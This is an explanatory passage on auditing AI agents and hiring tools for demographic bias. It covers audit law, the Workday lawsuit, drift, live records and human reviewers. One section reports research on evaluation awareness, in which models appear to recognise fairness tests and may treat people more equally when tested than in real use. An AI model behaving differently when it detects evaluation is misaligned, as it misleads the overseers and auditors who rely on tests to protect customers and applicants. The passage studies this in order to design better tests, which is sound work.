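New York City's Local Law 144 requires impact ratios for some hiring software. Under the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), employers may use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

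The rule calls for comparing real applicants, not matched pairs. An auditor must use historical data if there is enough of it, and may use test data only if there isn't. An employer with three years of records can't replace them with a name-swap test, but it may also run one. Like the shop's own refund records, historical data can't isolate the effect of a name, but it can show when a rule applied to everyone harms one group.

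Several employers may also pool their data in one audit. This gives larger samples, but the average can hide a problem at a single company, as it did in the field experiments on large employers.

The rule sets no minimum ratio. In one of its worked examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and under the rule the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply.

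In another worked example, every sex and race category has a ratio of at least 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.79. That group has just 17 women, 7 of whom were selected, so one more selection would raise its ratio to 0.90. The auditor could leave the group out of the ratios because it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary includes the reason and the group's numbers.

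The law doesn't cover some of the harms described earlier. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits address only race and gender, not age or disability. The rule also excludes software that only transcribes an interview, so an employer needn't audit a transcription program that garbles speech in some accents.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Other places are adding their own rules, including Illinois, which has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

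### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a test matched to the deployment. It places its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes CV sorting, credit scoring and exam scoring among its examples, but not ordinary refund agents.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the applicable date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

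Once the duties apply, providers of such systems must test them before release. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires them to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A main outcome chosen in advance, with a tolerance and an interval, would fit that wording well. The European Commission's *Article 10* page adds that providers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must also take into account the setting in which people will use the system, a requirement that a generic helpfulness benchmark would probably not meet.

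Neither article prescribes matched pairs or sets a maximum acceptable gap. Technical standards may eventually specify some of this, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Comparing outcomes for real people requires data on their ethnicity, health or religion, which EU law restricts. The 2026 amendment extends an existing exception so that companies using high-risk systems, as well as those providing them, may process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Matched tests largely avoid this problem because the tester invents the people in them.

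### The Workday case

The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* may show how US courts treat such evidence. Derek Mobley and three other applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them and people like them. On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the disputed claims to continue, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday must face claims under California's discrimination law, even from applicants who live elsewhere, because it allegedly designs and runs the software in the state. A disability claim also survived. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was itself an employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

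At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would make a valid claim, so the ruling did not settle whether the software discriminates. Workday denies the allegations. It told Reuters that its technology looks only at qualifications, not at protected traits (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page reports that in July Lin refused to let the company immediately appeal an earlier decision that applicants can sue under the federal age discrimination law.

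The main federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whatever its purpose. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using this theory in enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*), but the applicants' lawsuit has continued. Evidence for such a claim would normally come from selection rates among real applicants, much as in a New York audit. A name-swap test that found no gap would support Workday's statement that its software ignores protected traits, but would not rule out disparate impact.

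Both kinds of evidence could help test the disability claim, which is that the software can screen people out because of signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns consistent with treatment. A tester could submit the same résumé with and without a six-month gap in employment and record how often the decision changes. To estimate the effect on disabled applicants, the tester would also need to know how much more common such gaps are among them than among other applicants.

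## Whether test results hold in real use

Suppose the shop finds a gap well inside its tolerance and launches the agent. The shop knows how one version of the agent treated invented customers in 200 cases. It needs separate evidence to conclude that real customers called Emily and Lakisha will get equal treatment next month, because the agent may behave differently in a test, the software may change, and real customers will ask for things the test left out. Staff who review the agent's decisions can also change who gets a refund.

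### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use might treat people more equally in the test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that Llama-3.3-70B internally distinguishes the two. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, and used the average difference in activations between testing and deployment contexts to define a direction. They then scored new text by how far its activations pointed that way. Their chosen score ranked a test prompt above a real-use prompt about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each of four sets of deception tests as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between evaluation and deployment in all six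 open models it studied.

A model can carry this signal without acting on it. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues told the model to do badly on a knowledge test, then shifted its activations along the direction they had found, which restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It is also hard to measure reliably whether a model recognizes a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that questions that reveal recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

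None of that work concerns fairness tests, though Gao and Kreiss (2025) come closer in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*. They gave six open models descriptions of people, such as someone with long hair, and measured which pronoun each model was most likely to use. When the prompt mentioned gender or looked like a test question, the models shifted from "he" towards "they". But asking for a "gendered pronoun" also changes the question slightly, so the shift may not come from recognising a test.

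*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had fourteen models divide $10,000 among people who had asked for help with rent, medical bills or education. In the obvious version of the test, the requests differed only in the names. In the disguised version, the people's situations differed too, and Lukk rotated the names among them so that no group had the more sympathetic situations.

| | Obvious test | Disguised test |
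|---|---|---|
| Equal split when race varied (median model) | 100% | 2% |
| Equal split when gender varied (median model) | 100% | 28% |
| Average race gap | $36 | $121 |
| Average gender gap | $25 | $102 |

*Results from Lukk.*

Lukk offers three explanations: the models may have detected the test, learned a response to prompts that look like the bias tests in their training data, or split the money equally because the requests were equally deserving. Lukk supports the first two by noting that the models rarely split the money equally when the requests differed only in the cause of the person's trouble. But the third could also explain this, since the cause of someone's trouble, unlike their name, can be a reason to give them more.

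In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five recent models rank four candidates whose applications differed only in a name, or only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. The models declared a tie every time in both versions, so the ties aren't specific to race. When asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time in both versions. Because the applications were nearly identical and the models usually recognized the test, the experiment can't separate which of these produced the ties.

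The larger gaps in Lukk's disguised test may also be partly noise. When situations differ, the amounts vary, so even a fair model will show some gap by chance. Lukk averaged the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, so chance gaps don't cancel out. A version of the test with all the names from one group would show how much of the $121 is noise, but the main results don't include one.

Vohra and Ravikiran did include such a control, and their disguised tests in hiring, lending and medical triage found no demographic gap that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, a larger follow-up ruled out a ranking penalty as big as the largest Lukk had found. The lending and triage tests were too small to rule out a penalty that large. All the tests used names as the only demographic cue and just twelve basic applications per field.

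Models often recognise an obvious fairness test, but the evidence that this hides discrimination is weak. The shop can still reduce the risk with little effort. Its agent sees one customer per conversation, so it never sees Emily and Lakisha together. The test accounts should look like real ones, with ordinary order histories and no name like "Test Customer 7".

It can also replay a few hundred real requests in the test environment, under the customers' original names, and compare the decisions with the live ones. Some will differ because the agent's decisions vary from run to run. But if customers with names like Lakisha get noticeably more refunds in the replays than they did from the live agent, and customers with names like Emily do not, the test understates the gap. Comparing the groups is necessary because overall agreement can be high even when the test misses the failures that matter,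 as with the copy of Rufus.

### When the system changes

A test result describes the system as it was when it was tested. Hiring tests have found race gaps in different directions across model generations, and adding a company's own text to the prompt created gaps that didn't appear with a bare prompt. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, concludes that no name-swap study is "a portable fairness certificate", because the results depend on factors including the model version, the prompt, the task and the population.

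The shop may not know that its model has changed. Lukk points out that providers regularly update models without changing their names. Some providers offer dated versions that stay fixed, and a company that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the same version indefinitely. If the shop uses neither option, it should ask its supplier for notice of updates.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no detectable effect on the gap when they reworded their hiring instructions in two ways or, separately, when they had the models submit decisions through a software tool instead of as text. But the shop can't know in advance which edits are harmless, so it needs a rule for when to test again.

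| What happened | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a supplier's update under the old name | All cases |
| New instructions or refund policy | All cases, after finding the new borderline ones |
| New tool, filter or speech software | Cases that use it |
| New market, product range or group of customers | New cases for them |
| A shift in refund rates, handovers or complaints that nobody can explain | A sample first, then all cases if the sample looks different |
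| Six months without any known change | A sample |

*A possible retesting rule for the shop. The six months are a matter of judgement.*

Test results can drift even when nobody changes the model. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied software that recommends candidates to recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They measured the ratio of women's chance of appearing among the top recommendations to men's. This ratio rose by about 0.002 a month, or more than 0.05 over 27 months, although Jobindex never retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the mix of people in the CV database had changed. The drift in this case was towards equality, but it could as easily be away from it.

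*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) also recommends repeating tests after model updates. It found small biases in how Jev, one of the systems in Priest's test of financial complaints, screened CVs.

When the shop retests, it should compare the new gap with its tolerance instead of testing whether the gap has changed significantly. The planned test has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If two rounds are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.1 × √2, or about 3 points. The gap would have to change by more than 8 points for the shop to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and by then it might be far outside the tolerance.

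### What live records add

Even a carefully chosen set of test cases will miss some of the cues and requests that the shop's customers bring. Someone may write half in Spanish, mention a prison sentence or attach a letter from a mosque. The story a person tells can matter more than their name. In Lukk's experiment, people who blamed an outside event such as a layoff got $469 more on average than those whose own choice had caused the problem. People who said they were recovering from a problem such as drinking got $795 more than people with the same problem who didn't mention recovery. Both differences are several times the race gap.

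An agent that handles late refund requests has to decide what counts as a good reason for a delay. If real customers in one group more often have reasons the agent is less likely to accept, such as an unreliable post office or a shift they couldn't leave, that group will get fewer refunds. A matched test won't reveal this gap because it gives the same reason to customers named Emily and Lakisha.

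Live records can show how often people in different groups get worse outcomes, and where. For each conversation, the shop can log the request, the decision, the money returned, the number of messages and whether the customer gave up, then break these figures down by group. The breakdown has to be fairly detailed. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites an audit of a public employment service in which equal overall results for men and women could hide disparities by age, salary level and combinations of characteristics.

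A gap between groups' outcomes in live records is not by itself evidence of discrimination, because groups differ in what they ask for. Suppose the agent refunds 80% of broken items and 40% of items that customers no longer want, whoever the customer is. A group that makes a larger share of its requests for unwanted items will then have a lower overall refund rate, even though the agent treats the same request the same way for everyone.

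| | Share of requests about broken items | Share about unwanted items | Overall refund rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with names like Emily's | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| Customers with names like Lakisha's | 60% | 40% | 64% |

*Invented figures.*

The overall gap is 6 points even though the agent treats the same request the same way whichever group it comes from. Overall rates can also come out equal when the agent is harder on one group, if that group brings stronger cases.

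The usual remedy is to compare like with like. For each kind of request k, let r_a,k and r_b,k be the two groups' refund rates and w_k its share of all requests. The adjusted gap is

Σ w_k × (r_a,k − r_b,k),

which is zero in the example. The adjustment is only as good as the categories, though. If the agent itself files each request, and files Lakisha's broken kettle under "no longer wanted", the adjusted gap will look smaller than the real one. Someone should check a sample of the labels against the conversations, without seeing the names. The shop should also report the unadjusted gap, because a policy that treats everyone alike may still be one it wants to change.

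Live figures take time to accumulate. If a tenth of the shop's 2,000 late requests a month come from the group of interest, the monthly difference in refund rates has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so a 6-point gap would often look like chance. After three months the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, low enough to detect that gap about four times out of five. A sudden jump in one month is a reason to rerun the matched test, which can show whether the name is responsible.

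### Customers whose group is unknown

The shop can compare groups in its records only if it knows who belongs to each, and most shops never ask about race or first language. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 because it didn't want recruiters to take gender into account. Kaya and Bogers therefore had to infer it for many people. They used about 600,000 names of users who had stated their gender to find the most common gender for each first name, then assigned the remaining people a gender on that basis. In a test on people whose gender was known, the method gave an answer for 94.5% of them and was almost always right when it did.

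Race is harder to infer. A common method in the United States combines surname and address. Let P(g | s) be the share of people with surname s who belong to group g, and P(a | g) the share of group g who live in area a. The probability that a customer belongs to group g is then

P(g | s) × P(a | g) / Σ_h P(h | s) × P(a | h),

where the sum runs over all groups h. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If 3 in every 10,000 Black people live in the customer's area and 1 in every 10,000 white people do, the probability that the customer is Black is 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%. The method assumes that, within a group, a person's surname says nothing further about where they live.

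Mistakes in this step usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the agent refunds 70% of white customers and 64% of Black customers. Of the customers the shop labels Black, 80% are Black and the rest are white. Of those it labels white, 95% are white and the rest are Black. If the mistakes have nothing to do with refunds, the shop will observe

- 0.80 × 64% + 0.20 × 70% = 65.2% for customers labelled Black
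- 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 64% = 69.7% for customers labelled white.

The true gap of 6 points appears as 4.5 points. The observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by a factor, which is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1. Here the factor is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75. A shop that knows its accuracies can divide the observed gap by this factor to recover the true gap.

The correction fails if the shop's mistakes about race are related to how the agent treats people. Suppose the agent reacts to surnames, and the shop also uses surnames to infer race. Of 1,000 Black customers, the shop correctly identifies 800, and the agent refunds 63% of them. The other 200 have surnames common among white people, so the shop mistakes them for white and the agent refunds 70% of them, the same rate as for white customers. The agent therefore refunds 64.4% of Black customers overall, and the true gap is 5.6 points.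 But if the shop mislabels no white customers, it will observe a gap of 7 points, and dividing by a correction factor would make that overestimate larger.

Asking customers their race and first language is more reliable than guessing. The shop could invite a random sample of customers to take a voluntary survey, store the answers where the agent can't see them, and use them to check its guesses. People who answer may differ from those who don't. There is little alternative to asking about first language, since many people with Spanish surnames speak only English. A matched test requires neither guesses nor a survey, which is one reason to run it even when the shop has good records.

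### Staff who review the decisions

Many companies rely on people to catch a system's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. At these organisations, the software and the reviewer together determine an applicant's outcome, so a test of the software alone doesn't measure it.

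In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations. Each person completed four rounds, with four minutes per round to choose three of five candidates. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants did one round without advice, one with balanced recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, and two with recommendations that the researchers had rigged to favour one group.

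| Recommendations for high-status jobs | Chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25% |
| Always favoured non-white candidates | 9% |

*Results from Wilson and colleagues.*

Without biased advice, people showed no preference for either group in these jobs. When the advice was biased, they mostly followed it, whichever group it favoured, and even those who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were often swayed. The 90% figure makes the effect on candidates sound more extreme than it is, because participants who chose three of the four qualified people had to take at least one from each group. White candidates would therefore be selected about 95% of the time and the others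 55%, which is still an impact ratio of only 0.58.

The experiment made it easy to follow the advice because the four candidates were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by accepting a recommendation. The participants were also recruited online rather than from HR departments.

Professional recruiters at Jobindex seem to have reduced their system's gender imbalance. Kaya and Bogers analysed records from 58,765 vacancies. The recruiters could look at the software's recommendations before searching for candidates themselves, or go straight to their own search. The ratio below is women's chance of selection divided by men's, among everyone whose CV was available.

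| Candidates | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations | 0.71 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from the recommendations | 0.79 |
| People whom they then found by searching | 0.88 |
| Everyone they contacted for these vacancies | 0.85 |
| Everyone contacted for vacancies where recruiters skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |

*Results from Kaya and Bogers. The first four rows cover the same 37,070 vacancies.*

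The first two rows give the best evidence of correction, because they compare the software's choices with the recruiters' choices for the same jobs. The comparison with the last row is weaker because recruiters decided when to skip the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so the two sets of vacancies probably differ. The ratios also don't adjust for qualifications, and a ratio below 1 doesn't by itself show discrimination.

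The two results are compatible because the reviewers worked under different conditions. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, who typically looked at more than 80 CVs per vacancy and could search beyond the list. Wilson's participants saw names and ethnic associations, had about a minute per résumé and could choose only from the five people in front of them. More time and a wider choice may well help reviewers correct a system, but neither study tested these factors separately.

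Staff at the shop see only the requests that the agent passes to them, so they can't correct its outright refusals. If the agent refuses Lakisha outright but passes Emily's request to a kind colleague, human review widens the gap between them. The shop should record outcomes both before and after review. It could also add some matched cases to the staff's queue, after telling staff that this happens from time to time, and vary whether they can see the agent's recommendation.

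### Field tests

Ideally, researchers would measure the gap in how a system treats different groups in a test, then compare it with what happens to real users. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines laboratory and field testing in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST says the field tests should help show whether, how often and for whom an interaction does good or harm.

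*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. Testers put each application through up to three kinds of trial: fixed prompts, deliberate attempts to break its rules, and ordinary use. The tasks were planning a trip, planning a meal and discussing a television series without giving away the plot. The meal task stood in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, because the application had to respect each person's diet.

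| Example application | Fixed prompts | Attempts to break it | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

*Risk scores out of 10 from NIST (2025). Higher is worse.*

The fixed prompts made the travel and television applications look safer than ordinary use did, and the meal planner look much riskier. The same pattern appears in the scores from trained annotators alone, so it doesn't come only from the testers' own opinions. One reason for the meal planner's result may be that its fixed prompts were unusually demanding, with a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for food "the more raw, the better" in one short list. The figures show that laboratory tests can make an application look either safer or riskier than field use does, but with one application per task, they can't establish how well laboratory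 scores predict field results in general.

The pilot's published scores don't compare demographic groups, so the pilot provides no evidence on whether a gap found in paired tests carries over to real use. Its "ordinary use" also involved recruited testers following a scenario, not customers with money at stake. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for such evaluations. Waters argues for combining scenarios with field tests and notes that observing people over longer periods can also catch changes in how they use a system.

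No published study appears to have measured a gap in a matched test before launch and then checked it against live outcomes. The shop could do this itself with a small software change that hides the customer's name from the agent in a random half of late requests. Customers in the two halves would be alike on average, so if those with names like Lakisha's got more refunds when the agent couldn't see the name, the name must have been costing them money. The shop could then compare that effect with the result of its matched test.

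With 200 such requests a month, it would take about eleven months to detect a 6-point effect reliably. The shop would first have to check that the agent still works without a name, since one of the models in the Japanese hiring test refused many applications when a placeholder replaced the name. The experiment also covers only the name. A customer's dialect can't be withheld in the same way, because it is part of the message the agent has to read.
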